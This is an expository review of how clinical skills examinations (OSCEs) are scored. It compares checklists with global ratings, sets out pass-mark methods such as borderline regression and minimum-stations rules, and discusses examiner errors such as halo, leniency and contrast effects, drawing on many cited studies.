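Wood and Pugh tested how far the 1999 result applied outside psychiatry. They compared how checklist and rating scores changed with training across 27 stations, drawn from three administrations of a nine-station OSCE for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Only one station had ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally.

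One station in 27 is about what chance would produce. If each comparison used the usual 5% significance threshold, 27 comparisons would give an average of 1.35 false positives even if the formats never differed.

The other 13 stations fit neither description. Both scores might have risen by different amounts, both might have stayed flat, or the checklist scores might have risen alone. Flat scores on both forms would suggest that the task was a poor test of expertise under either format, whereas ratings would still have an advantage if they rose more steeply. Wood and Pugh conclude that checklists were as sensitive to training as ratings at most stations, but the two scores rose equally at only 13 of the 27, so that conclusion depends partly on the less clear-cut stations. The evidence against the 1999 pattern is stronger, since 26 of the 27 stations did not show it.

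Halman, Fu and Pugh (2020) got a similar result with 91 internal medicine residents on nine cases. They used a checklist and three kinds of rating, including an entrustability scale, on which an examiner judges how far to trust a resident with the task. Scores on all four forms differed greatly by year of training. The two studies are not fully independent, because Pugh co-wrote both and both examined internal medicine residents with nine-station tests.

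Both formats also recognized expertise when the marker didn't know whose work it was. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013) had 45 physicians scan the same healthy man's heart with ultrasound. A third were interns with four hours of instruction, a third cardiology residents and a third consultants. One expert, who saw only the images, first gave every scan a global rating from 1 to 5, then scored them all on a checklist worth up to 440 points.

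| | Interns | Residents | Consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median global rating | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Median checklist score | 110 | 264 | 307 |
| Median time for the scan, in minutes | 35 | 22 | 17 |

The global rating correlated with level of expertise at 0.76 and the checklist at 0.74. All the differences between groups were significant on both forms, including the one between residents and consultants on the global rating, even though those two groups had equal medians.

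The consultants took half as long as the interns and still had much higher checklist scores. They didn't lose points for working quickly because the checklist covered the finished images, and national guidelines specified which images everyone should produce. Consultants could save time getting a good view of the heart, but they still had to include it.

This checklist was also unusual because it graded nearly every item from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing image. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that these graded items may explain why their checklist did better than the yes-or-no lists in earlier studies. If so, the problem with those lists is the yes-or-no scoring, and a school could keep separate items as long as the examiner graded each one.

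### Ratings in a licensing examination

By far the largest comparison gives ratings an advantage but raises doubts about what they measure. Smee's *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies* (2007) used data from 1,587 candidates and 190 physician examiners in a medical licensing OSCE. The two cases concerned depression and delirium (acute confusion). Two physicians scored each case, one with a checklist and the other with a rating scale. Both also rated how the candidate interacted with the patient.

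The first of Smee's two studies used rating scales written for each case. Their internal consistency was 0.87 and 0.79, compared with 0.55 and 0.64 for the checklists. As in the simulation studies, examiners' overall impressions may partly explain the gap.

Smee also tested how well a three-variable model of expertise predicted who passed and who failed each case. The measure of fit for this kind of model is usually

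$$R_L^2 = 1 - \frac{\ln L_{\text{model}}}{\ln L_0},$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the likelihood of the actual results under the model and $L_0$ is their likelihood if every candidate had the same chance of passing. A value of zero means that the three variables didn't help at all. For decisions based on the rating scales, $R_L^2$ was 16.4% in both cases. For decisions based on checklists, it was 12.7% in one case and 5.7% in the other. The ratings did better, but even their pass and fail decisions had only a modest connection with the model.

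The doubts come from the scores for patient interaction. Of all the correlations Smee examined, the highest were between the rating scales and the interaction scores. These were correlations corrected for unreliability, using the formula

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}},$$

in which $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two scores. The correction helps the less reliable form more. For example, if the interaction score had a reliability of 0.80, an observed correlation of 0.50 would become 0.60 for a rating scale with a reliability of 0.87, but 0.75 for a checklist with a reliability of 0.55. The rating scales still came out on top, so their greater reliability is unlikely to be the reason.

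Smee concluded that the rating scales might not be measuring the intended part of clinical expertise. An examiner who liked how a candidate talked to the patient may have given higher grades for everything else. Communication is a large part of good care in a depression case, which may be why that case's rating scale had the strongest evidence of validity. But a candidate can communicate very well with a confused patient and still miss the infection causing the confusion. Smee questioned whether rating scales suit every OSCE case.

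The same doubt applies to the 1999 study. It also used psychiatry stations, where it is especially easy for raters to mistake a good manner with the patient for general skill. The family physicians may have earned their high ratings partly by being at ease with patients. That ease does come from experience, but it isn't the only thing a school wants to test.

### Seniority and competence

Most of these studies assume that doctors with more training are more competent, and test which format agrees better with training level. The assumption is reasonable for large groups but less so for individuals. Nielsen and colleagues cite earlier research in which competence in heart ultrasound was unrelated to the length of a doctor's training or the number of scans performed. They therefore grouped their own participants by professional position, but one consultant still scored 109 on the checklist,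 just below the interns' median.

If training level were only a noisy measure of competence, the noise should make both formats look worse. A bigger problem arises if one format also responds to seniority itself. An examiner may recognize a senior resident or be impressed by a confident manner, and this can influence a global rating more easily than a checklist item. Suppose competence explains half the variance in training level. A perfect measure of competence would then explain 50% of that variance, and a rating that explained 71% would look better only because it also measured something else.

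Regehr and colleagues partly answered this. They also used their scores to predict independent evaluations of the results of the residents' operations, and found a very similar pattern. A resident's confident manner might influence the surgeon who is watching, but it shouldn't improve the finished work, so these results are stronger evidence for global ratings than the link with training level, at least in surgery.

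Researchers can also check scores against serious errors instead of seniority. Ma, McLaughlin and colleagues (2012) compared a global rating scale with two checklists, of 10 and 21 items, for inserting a catheter into a large central vein. Eleven candidates (32%) scored over 80% on both checklists but were rated incompetent on the global scale, and all 11 had made serious errors. The checklists clearly did not penalize these errors enough, though adding the errors to the lists, or failing anyone who made them, might have fixed this.

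In the same study, a checklist score below 80% was a strong sign of incompetence. The fewer-steps explanation would predict the opposite, since low scores ought to include some experts who took sensible shortcuts. The task probably explains the difference. Leaving out a step when inserting a catheter is usually a mistake, but a doctor who skips a question in an interview may not need the answer.

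### Two stations are a small sample of checklists

The 1999 study had 42 participants but only two stations, and the number of stations matters more for a claim about checklists in general. If the checklists for those stations gave too much credit for routine questions, 42 participants could be enough to show clearly that those lists were bad, but the result wouldn't apply to other lists. Wood and Pugh's 27 stations are a much better sample, although they come from one specialty. The review by Ilgen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the two formats, which suggests that they seldom rank people in opposite orders, at least on technical tasks.

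The fewer-steps explanation is an objection to checklists that reward thoroughness, and a checklist doesn't have to do that. In *Clinically discriminating checklists versus thoroughness checklists* (2014), faculty at four Chicago medical schools wrote checklists of about 20 items for six standardized-patient cases, and four clinicians then picked out the items that helped distinguish between the competing diagnoses. The researchers compared the long and short versions using the scores of 155 final-year students, and expected the validity evidence to favour the short ones.

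Pruning the checklist this way can change the ranking at the chest-pain station. Suppose a panel keeps only four of the ten items: where the pain is and whether it spreads; what makes it better or worse; whether there is breathlessness, sweating or nausea; and the ECG. Candidate A's lead of 9 to 6 becomes a tie at 3 to 3. An extra point for the correct diagnosis, which made little difference on the long list, now puts B ahead by 4 to 3. The results from Neufeld and colleagues are a good reason to include that point, since diagnosis improved with training while most measures of process did not.

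A panel could also base its list on what experienced doctors do when they see the patient, instead of what they think a student ought to ask. Nendaz and colleagues estimated that a reliable list would need at least three doctors per case. But they doubted that recording the information collected would be enough to assess competence, and suggested also looking at the structure and style of the interview. These may be hard to turn into checklist items. After classifying every utterance on their tapes, Hodges and colleagues concluded that the patterns that distinguished experts were too subtle to count.

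## How should item marks be combined, and where should the pass mark fall?

After choosing the items on a score sheet, a panel must decide how to combine the marks and what score is needed to pass. Most candidates would get the same outcome under any sensible rule. The choice matters for those near the pass mark, where a school can pass someone who isn't competent (a wrong pass) or fail someone who is (a wrong fail).

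### Sums, weights and essential actions

In the chest-pain example, simply adding up the item marks could wrongly pass Candidate A, who missed the heart attack, and wrongly fail Candidate B, who skipped routine questions. The main strength of this method is that an examiner's mistake on one item rarely changes the result.

A panel can give important actions more points, but this usually changes the ranking less than one might expect, because candidates who do well on some items tend to do well on others. Suppose a checklist has ten items with the same spread of marks, and every pair of items correlates at 0.2. If the panel doubles the weight of five items, the new total correlates with the plain sum at 0.98. If one item is instead worth five times as much as each of the others, the correlation is 0.91.

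Weighting items can still change some individual results. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, rescored a 13-station final-year examination taken by more than 250 students in Leeds. The original weighted scheme gave some items 0, 2 or 4 points for "not done", "done" and "done well". The simple scheme gave these items one point for "done well" and nothing otherwise. Reliability was almost the same, at 0.69 with weights and 0.68 without. But the decision on whether a student had to sit a further 12 stations changed for eight students (3%). Five met the standard only under the simple scheme and three only under the weighted one.

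Homer and colleagues put the effect at about 30% of borderline students, but this assumes that the borderline group was a tenth of the cohort and included all eight students. The simple scheme also removed credit for partial performance, so the weights alone may have had a smaller effect. The data don't show which scheme classified the eight students correctly.

A study they cite gives better evidence for weighting items. Kahraman, Clauser and Margolis (2008) compared weighting methods in the clinical skills part of the US licensing examination. Scores that used expert-chosen weights were more closely related to candidates' clinical knowledge and written documentation than equally weighted scores.

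Making an action essential prevents candidates who omit it from passing on their other marks, but it also lets a single mark fail a candidate. Suppose a competent candidate has a 95% chance of getting credit for each essential action and an incompetent one has a 60% chance. With one essential action, 5% of competent candidates fail and 60% of incompetent ones meet the requirement. With five, if the chances are independent, only $0.60^5 \approx 8\%$ of incompetent candidates meet it, but $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$ of competent ones fail. A school should therefore keep the list of essential actions short and reserve it for actions whose omission would be dangerous by itself.

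### Better items

A panel can also reduce wrong decisions by improving the items. In the Chicago study, the short checklists of diagnostically useful items did better than the long ones on most measures:

| Measure | Long checklist | Short checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized patients' accuracy in marking (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Average item discrimination | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
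| Reliability across cases | 0.504 | 0.533 |

Item discrimination is how well an item separates strong candidates from weak ones. Removing items normally lowers internal consistency, so the rise from 0.80 to 0.92 suggests that the discarded items mostly added noise. *Clinically discriminating checklists versus thoroughness checklists* attributes this to students performing thoroughness items without thinking. The gain across cases was much smaller. By the Spearman-Brown formula, adding a seventh case to the six would have produced a slightly larger gain.

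Checklists might also improve if they gave credit for partly completed actions, an idea that Pugh and colleagues took up in *Done or Almost Done?* (2016). Nielsen and colleagues thought graded items might explain why their ultrasound checklist identified expertise so well. But an extra option also gives examiners another way to disagree. In *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation*, experts rated recordings of 23 people placing a breathing tube in a simulated newborn. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64 with two options per item and 0.58 with three. The two-option scores also correlated more strongly with a global assessment of skill. The statistic may explain part of the gap in agreement, because the usual form of Fleiss' kappa treats "done" versus "partly done" as just as serious a disagreement as "done" versus "not done". Still, the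 study gives no reason to add a middle option to every item.

### Borderline regression

A fixed pass mark of 50% takes no account of how hard a station is. In the modified Angoff method, a panel estimates before the examination how likely a barely competent candidate is to do each item, and averages the estimates. *Borderline regression* instead uses examiners' judgments of the candidates they actually saw. It works like this:

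1. At each station, the examiner fills in the checklist and separately gives a global grade. At Leeds, the grades are 0 for a clear fail, 1 for borderline, 2 for a clear pass, 3 for a very good pass and 4 for an excellent pass.
2. After the examination, the school plots every candidate's checklist score against their grade.
3. It fits the straight line that best predicts the score from the grade.
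4. The value of the line at the borderline grade becomes the station's pass mark.

Suppose the fitted line for a station is

$$\text{score} = 42 + 11 \times \text{grade}.$$

With borderline at grade 1, the pass mark is $42 + 11 \times 1 = 53$. The line predicts a score of 42 for a clear fail and 64 for a clear pass. If a scale puts borderline at a different grade, that grade replaces the 1 in the calculation. In an example from *Evaluating the validity evidence of an OSCE*, borderline was grade 2 and the line gave a pass mark of 72.

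Examiners' grades are used to set the pass mark, but whether a candidate passes depends only on the checklist score. A candidate with 50 points fails this station even if the examiner graded the performance a clear pass, and a candidate with 58 passes even if the examiner graded it a clear fail.

The older borderline group method sets the pass mark at the average checklist score of candidates graded borderline. *How to measure the quality of the OSCE* (Pell, Fuller and colleagues, 2010) recommends having at least 20 such candidates. The paper favours regression because it uses everyone's scores and works even if nobody is graded borderline. The methods often give similar pass marks. Smee, Coetzee and colleagues (2022) compared three borderline methods on a 12-station examination of 112 nurses in Canada, and all the pass marks fell between 64% and 65%. The group method gave the lowest pass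 mark and was the most affected by low scores within the borderline group.

Borderline regression has weaknesses too. With few candidates, a few unusual scores can tilt the line, and *Setting defensible standards in small cohort OSCEs* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) notes that people consider the method problematic with fewer than about 50. It also treats the grades as equally spaced, so the straight line may put the pass mark in the wrong place if examiners see a much bigger gap between a fail and a borderline performance than between a very good and an excellent one. *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories* examines this assumption.

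Some schools then add one standard error of measurement to the overall pass mark so that fewer candidates pass by luck. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* calculates this error as $\text{SD} \times \sqrt{1-\alpha}$, where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. With an alpha of 0.75, the pass mark rises by half a standard deviation. The higher mark reduces wrong passes but produces more wrong fails.

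### What a weak fit reveals

The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variance in checklist scores that the global grades account for. Pell and colleagues' 2010 guide treats a value above 0.5 as reasonable. A much lower value means the examiners' grades depended on something the checklist didn't measure, or the checklist gave credit for things they didn't value.

A weak fit can also move the pass mark. The least-squares line always passes through the average grade $\bar{x}$ and the average score $\bar{y}$, and its slope is $r s_y / s_x$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two measures and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of grades and scores. The pass mark at borderline grade $x_B$ is therefore

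$$\bar{y} - r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}\,(\bar{x} - x_B).$$

In the invented station, suppose the average grade is 2 and the average score is 64. If the correlation halved and nothing else changed, the slope would fall from 11 to 5.5 and the pass mark would rise from 53 to 58.5. A poorly written checklist can therefore make a station harder to pass even when examiners are no stricter.

In the 2010 guide, a station on needle-stick injuries had an $R^2$ of 0.40, and students given a clear fail had a very wide range of checklist scores. Weaker students could earn many marks for going through the process without making the safe decisions the station was meant to test. The school rewrote the station, and at another station with a poor fit, it grouped many low-level items into fewer, broader ones.

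A high $R^2$ doesn't prove that a station is good. If the description of each grade is too detailed, examiners may just convert the checklist score into a grade, and the two measures then agree because one is derived from the other.

### How often the two measures disagree

Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, looked at disagreements over who should pass. At one station, which 230 students took, the results were:

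| | Grade of clear pass or better | Grade of borderline or clear fail |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on the checklist | 166 | 26 |
| Failed on the checklist | 9 | 29 |

The measures disagreed about 35 students (15%). This station had an $R^2$ of 0.60, so a station can have an acceptable fit and still produce a fair number of disagreements. But all 26 students in the top right cell had a borderline grade rather than a clear fail. Only the nine students in the bottom left cell (4%) got directly contradictory results.

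Pell and colleagues selected eight stations to illustrate different problems, and disagreement between the checklist and the global grade ranged from 6% to 15% across them. At six of the eight, more students passed the checklist without getting a clear-pass grade than failed it despite getting one. They estimated that 15–20% of all their stations had a substantial disparity between the two measures, a lopsided split of borderline students into passes and fails, or both.

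To find stations that need attention, they used McNemar's test. If $b$ students pass only on the checklist and $c$ pass only on the global grade, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(26-9)^2}{35} \approx 8.3,$$

well above the usual threshold of 3.84. They also devised their own version, which divides $(b-c)^2$ by a tenth of the number of students and flags any value of 4 or more. Both statistics measure whether the disagreements lean one way. A station with 30 disagreements in each direction would score zero on both, so a school should check the total number as well.

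Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, studied 93 fourth-year students in Saudi Arabia who took two ten-station examinations. The $R^2$ between checklist scores and global grades ranged from 0.35 to 0.87 and was below 0.5 at four of the 20 stations. The lowest value came from a physical examination station where the average score was 98%, with little variation for the grades to explain. The other three below 0.5 were history-taking stations, but another history-taking station reached 0.85, so the type of task doesn't explain much by itself.

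Khan and Khan suggest letting the checklist anchor pass-fail decisions at stations with a weak fit and using the global rating for borderline students. The needle-stick station is a good reason to be cautious, because relying on the checklist makes matters worse when a bad checklist caused the weak fit.

Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores*, reported a closer match among 36 final-year students at 15 stations in Rwanda, with a correlation of 0.92 between overall scores. Average scores were 84% on the checklist and 94% on the global rating. The global average was higher mostly because the researchers converted a pass to 100%, a borderline grade to 60% and a fail to 20%, so even a barely adequate pass earned full marks.

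The researchers also reported that nobody fell below the checklist pass mark of 64.4% at any station, while examiners gave six failing grades out of 540. They concluded that global ratings catch weak students whom checklists miss. However, their other figures contradict the report that nobody fell below the pass mark. At a station with two failing grades, checklist scores and global ratings correlated at 0.87, which predicts a checklist score of about 50% for a student with a failing grade. The correlation could not have exceeded about 0.69 if everyone had scored at least 64.4%. The journal released the manuscript before editing it, and the claim about the six failing grades shouldn't carry much weight until someone resolves the discrepancy.

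### A minimum number of stations

Schools must also decide whether a high score at one station can make up for a low score at another. Suppose an examination has 18 stations, each with a pass mark of 50. A candidate who scores 45 at ten stations and 60 at eight has 930 points, more than the 900 needed to pass overall, despite failing most of the stations. Many schools and regulators prevent this with a conjunctive rule that candidates must also pass a minimum number of stations. The US clinical skills examination used a different conjunctive rule, which required candidates to pass each of three domains.

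Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, argue that examination designers use conjunctive standards partly as a safeguard, because they know that checklists miss things and that the mix of stations may not match the curriculum as well as planned. Requiring candidates to pass a minimum number of stations is easier to defend than a "killer station" that every candidate must pass, because a decision based on one station is unreliable. But schools usually fix the minimum in advance, so it doesn't change when an examination is unusually hard.

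Homer (2023), in *Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments*, tested alternatives on 18,490 attempts across 442 sittings of PLAB 2, the clinical examination for international medical graduates who want to work in the United Kingdom. The number of stations passed was only slightly less reliable than the total score (0.73 versus 0.76), even though it treats a narrow fail the same as a bad one.

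Homer's preferred method uses regression across the whole examination to set the minimum number of stations a candidate must pass. It fits a line that predicts the number of stations passed from the total score, then takes the value at the overall pass mark. In one sitting of 35 candidates, the line predicted 9.7 stations, so the minimum became ten. Two of the 11 candidates who failed did so only because of this rule. In examinations with the full 18 stations, the minimum ranged from ten to 13. In 68% of them it was 11, the number the examination's panel had fixed in advance.

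Across all the sittings, 3,838 attempts would have failed under the two standards together, 978 (25%) of them only on the number of stations. Homer had no separate measure of competence, so it's unclear how many of the 978 fails would have been wrong. Some must have been due to chance, because the method requires everyone to pass as many stations as the line predicts for a borderline candidate, and candidates who just reach the overall pass mark fall on both sides of that line.

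### Should a person or a formula combine the parts?

An examiner who gives a single global rating can allow for exceptions that no scoring rule covers. But in other fields, psychologists have mostly found that experts combine information poorly in their heads.

In *Expert measurement and mechanical combination* (1972), Einhorn had three pathologists examine biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated nine features of each slide and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long patients survived. A regression formula that combined the same pathologists' feature ratings did predict survival to some extent, which suggests that the pathologists had seen useful information but had not combined it well in their overall ratings.

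Einhorn needed the survival times to work out the weights, and a school rarely has comparable data. Dawes's *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) suggests that it may not need such data. In one of the studies Dawes reviewed, judges predicted the grades of graduate students from ten facts about each. Their predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.33 on average. Adding up the ten facts with equal weights gave 0.60, compared with 0.57 for regression weights tested on new cases. In another study, an admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with what faculty later thought of the students, while an equally weighted sum of three facts from their applications reached 0.48. People still had to choose the facts and know whether a higher or lower value of each was better.

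Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) studied a task closer to examining in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. People at scientific meetings rated talks either as a whole or on separate aspects, and those who rated separate aspects agreed more closely with one another. The talks had no correct score, so this is evidence only about reliability.

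These studies support breaking a judgment into parts when experts judge each part and a formula is used to combine their scores. Einhorn's pathologists judged how marked each feature was, which is closer to a domain-based rating than to a list of yes-or-no items. A formula can't use information that nobody recorded. This may be why the surgeons' global ratings in Regehr and colleagues' study predicted training level better than their checklists did, even though the checklists had the advantage of being combined mechanically. A fairer test would have the same surgeons grade several aspects of each operation and compare the sum of those grades with their overall rating.

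## What mistakes do examiners make under each format?

Examiners who give global ratings go wrong mainly by applying different standards or by letting one impression affect everything else. Those who use checklists make mistakes when they overlook actions or read an item differently from the person who wrote it. A first impression can also influence which items they tick.

### Halo

The *halo effect* occurs when an examiner fails to distinguish between separate aspects of a performance, according to *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*. It may explain why the rating scales in Smee's licensing study correlated most highly with the scores for patient interaction.

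Halo is hard to measure because someone who is good at one skill is often good at others. *Beyond reliability* notes that there is no standard method and uses the spread of a rater's scores within a performance. But a small spread could also mean the performance was equally good throughout.

*Rater Errors in a Clinical Skills Assessment of Medical Students* (2007) found a halo effect in only one of 17 standardized patients who rated 173 students on six skills. Four were inconsistent, and four used only the high end of the scale. But this kind of analysis picks out raters who differ from the rest, so it could miss a halo effect that all of them shared. Raters can share one, since *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes where independent raters agreed but still showed both leniency and halo.

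First impressions are one possible source of halo. In *The Influence of First Impressions on Subsequent Ratings within an OSCE Station*, Wood, Chan and colleagues (2017) had 23 physicians rate six videotaped candidates after 60 seconds and again at the end. The correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0.05 to 0.56 across candidates and was significant for only three of the six. Even those three correlations could reflect leniency rather than first impressions, because a lenient physician would tend to give higher ratings both times.

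### Leniency and severity

Examiners call strict colleagues hawks and lenient ones doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, describe "Examiner X" from a 1974 analysis of the British physicians' membership examination. Only 46.3% of X's 367 candidates passed, compared with 66.0% of the other candidates.

A low pass rate could also mean weak candidates or hard cases. McManus and colleagues could separate these explanations because, in the examination's newer clinical part, two examiners watched every encounter and graded it independently as a clear pass, pass, fail or clear fail. If one was consistently harsher, the candidate couldn't be the reason. Examiners also changed partners, which let the researchers place all 1,259 on one scale, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. Their model was of the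 form

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = C - T - M_k - E,$$

where $P_k/P_{k-1}$ is the odds of getting grade $k$ instead of the grade below, $C$ is the candidate's ability, $T$ the difficulty of the task, $M_k$ the difficulty of reaching that grade and $E$ the examiner's severity. If a candidate has an even chance of the higher grade with one examiner, the chance falls to about 27% with an examiner who is one unit more severe.

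McManus and colleagues found that examiners accounted for 12% of the variance due to candidates, stations and examiners, and candidates for 87%. Adjusting the 10,145 candidates' marks for examiner severity would have changed 2.6% of results from fail to pass and 1.5% from pass to fail. These percentages are fairly small, partly because each candidate received 14 grades from ten examiners. The researchers thought that pairing a severe examiner with a lenient one would be easier to justify than adjusting marks afterwards.

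Severity can matter much more than this. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a communication skills OSCE in which examiners' severity accounted for 44% of the variance in scores and students' ability for only 10.3%. Those examiners used a 28-item guide, so a long list of items doesn't prevent the problem. A detailed marking sheet doesn't prevent it either. In *Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects*, McKinstry, Cameron and colleagues (2004) studied 399 students whose supervisors marked their projects using such a sheet, and the supervisors' marks were still about half a grade out of line with other markers'.

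### Contrast with the previous candidate

A *contrast effect* pushes a mark away from the standard of previous candidates, so an average candidate looks worse after an excellent one. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) summarizes three experiments in which doctors assessed trainees' consultations. The effect was typically about 0.6 standard deviations. It accounted for 24% of the variance in scores, more than the 18% due to assessors' general leniency or severity.

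In a real OSCE, the same researchers didn't find a contrast effect, which would have lowered scores after stronger candidates. Examiners scored videos shown between the live candidates, and the same video followed stronger candidates for some examiners and weaker ones for others. On a scale from 6 to 27, videos averaged 19.5 after stronger candidates and 18.9 after weaker ones, but the difference wasn't significant. Yeates and colleagues suggest that the preceding candidates may not have differed enough to produce the effect, or that clear scoring guidance prevented it.

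The videos' marks averaged 19.9 early in a session and 18.6 late in one. Nearly a quarter of all performances in the examination were close enough to the pass mark for that difference to change the result. But the live candidates' scores showed no significant decline, and earlier studies had found examiners becoming more lenient in one OSCE and stricter in another, which tiredness alone can't explain.

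### Missed actions and misread items

An examiner with a checklist can leave out a tick that the candidate earned or add one that the candidate didn't. *An analysis of standardised patient checklist errors* (2003) calls these errors of omission and commission. Omissions lower the total and commissions raise it, so a score can be about right even if several ticks are wrong.

To count examiners' errors, researchers need to know what the candidate did. In *Performance of standardized examinees*, residents were trained to earn particular scores and then took an examination, undetected by the standardized patients who marked them. The patients' marks differed from the plan on 84 of 659 items, or 13%. Some of these differences were due to the residents' own mistakes, although they followed their training about 97% of the time.

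When two examiners mark a checklist item differently, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about what the item requires or one of them wasn't paying attention. *Effects of item and rater characteristics on checklist recording* (2005) compared 3,179 pairs of marks from standardized patients and clinicians, who agreed 83% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64, implying that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement. Agreement was higher when the clinician had written the station and trained the patient, probably because it helps to know what the item's author meant.

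In *Interobserver variability among faculty in evaluations of residents' clinical skills*, LaMantia, Rennie and colleagues (1999) had 38 emergency physicians mark videos. At least 80% of them agreed on 74% of the checklist items for chest pain, but on only 45% for headache and 30% for abdominal pain. Their scores varied about as much with the checklists as with global ratings, but the comparison is loose because the physicians used each format for different encounters.

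### Do longer checklists overload examiners?

An examiner who is reading item 31 may miss the candidate doing item 12. Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada tested this with four ten-minute videos, scripted so that a student did some things satisfactorily and others not. A panel of four emergency physicians replayed the videos until they agreed on the correct marks. Then 57 physicians and senior residents, told to watch each video only once, marked two with 20-item checklists and two with 40-item ones. The longer checklists mixed the same 20 core items with 20 less important ones.

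Observers scored the core items with 85.6% accuracy using the short checklists and 84.5% using the long ones, which wasn't a significant difference. Accuracy varied much more by station, with averages from 73% to 93%, and by observer, with averages from 72.5% to 92.2%.

The longer lists lowered students' scores on the core items by 2.3 percentage points. Taken at face value, this drop and the net 1.1-point rise in errors imply that omissions rose by 1.7 points and commissions fell by 0.6, since $1.7 + 0.6 = 2.3$ and $1.7 - 0.6 = 1.1$. The rise in omissions fits a slight overload, in which observers missed a few more actions. But observers generally gave students the benefit of the doubt, so part of the drop corrected overly generous scores.

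These observers only had to watch and tick. A standardized patient also has to play the role, and often fills in the list afterwards from memory. Vu (1992), in *Standardized (simulated) patients' accuracy in recording clinical performance check-list items*, found that the length of the list did affect their accuracy, as did the type and clarity of the items. A school whose standardized patients do the marking therefore has more reason to keep its checklists short.

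### How much expertise does each format need?

*The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015) reports results that don't fit well with the natural assumption that global ratings require an expert and checklists don't. Six raters from Calgary, who had experience marking OSCEs, and six from Edinburgh, who had none, watched videos of 12 students putting a halter on a cow, bandaging a horse, suturing skin, and putting on a surgical gown and gloves. Every rater scored every performance, first on a checklist and then on a global form with six to eight scales.

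| Reliability of scores | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced raters (Calgary) | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| New raters (Edinburgh) | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The gap between the groups was twice as large for the checklist. But the experienced and new examiners came from different schools, so the study can't separate the effect of experience from that of local teaching or habits. The stations also came from Calgary, whose raters had trained there with checklists. The "new" examiners were new to marking OSCEs but didn't necessarily lack veterinary skill.

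By the study's variance estimates, about five-sixths of the error in the new raters' checklist scores came from case specificity, so the low figure of 0.42 doesn't mean that they disagreed with one another, either. The remaining variance, which includes unexplained disagreement between raters, was almost identical for both groups.

Differences in overall severity among the experienced raters still accounted for 15.6% of the variance in their global scores, but only 3.9% in their checklist scores. These differences didn't lower the reliabilities in the table, because every rater scored every student, so a harsh rater lowered all the students' scores equally. They would matter in an ordinary OSCE, where candidates on different circuits meet different examiners.

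Standardized patients usually have no medical training, but Jae, Kreiter and colleagues (2006), in *An experimental comparison of rater performance on an SP-based clinical skills exam*, found that their checklist scores were as reliable as those of experts and their global ratings were more reliable. The experts were more reliable with checklists than with global ratings, and training them through discussion made no significant difference. However, the experts rated from video and the patients rated live, so the two groups differed in more than expertise. The results concern reliability, not validity.

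Researchers disagree on whether experience makes examiners stricter. McManus and colleagues found that more experienced examiners were more severe, but *Standardized examinees* found that inexperienced examiners gave lower marks to borderline performances.

### Both forms in one sitting

Like most of the simulation studies, the veterinary study had each rater complete both forms. Read and colleagues acknowledge that doing the checklist first may have made the global ratings more consistent, because it familiarized raters with the items and the performance. An overall impression can also influence the checklist if an examiner forms it early and ticks doubtful items to match.

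Suppose half the variance in each score comes from the candidate's ability, a quarter from the examiner's personal impression of that candidate, and a quarter from errors specific to the form. If one examiner completes both forms, the scores share the ability and the impression, so they correlate at 0.75. If different examiners complete them, the scores share only the ability, so the correlation falls to 0.50. This makes the forms look much less interchangeable even though the forms themselves haven't changed.

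Regehr and colleagues had a surgeon at each station who gave only a global rating, but none who completed only the checklist. A cleaner comparison would randomly assign examiners to one form each and have them all watch the same performances.

### Is disagreement always error?

Training examiners and tightening checklists make sense if disagreement between examiners is error. Some researchers argue instead that experienced examiners notice different real features of the same performance, and that forcing them to agree loses information.

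In *OSCE rater cognition*, Hyde, Fessey and colleagues (2022) asked 31 senior doctors in England, Scotland and Ireland to think aloud while watching videos of competent candidates. Many considered OSCEs artificial and looked for signs of real experience, such as tapping the chest confidently or being at ease with patients. Experienced examiners were more willing to bend the instructions, while less experienced ones tended to stick to the checklist. One experienced examiner said they would always reward a good question about the patient's previous treatment, even if it might not be on the sheet.

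Some of what the examiners noticed was plainly relevant, but the interviews also suggest that a good impression can lead examiners to overlook omissions. One examiner was sure that a good candidate would "normally do the other things" the candidate had left out. Another, who gave great weight to rapport, admitted being less likely to notice a missed question when the rapport was good, which is close to a definition of the halo effect. The examiners had no checklist, so we can't tell from the study how often such thoughts change marks.

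Contrast and fatigue effects are also hard to defend as expert judgment, because a recorded performance is the same whenever an examiner watches it. Severity is less clear-cut. A strict examiner may have good reasons for a high standard, but which candidates get that examiner is still a matter of luck.
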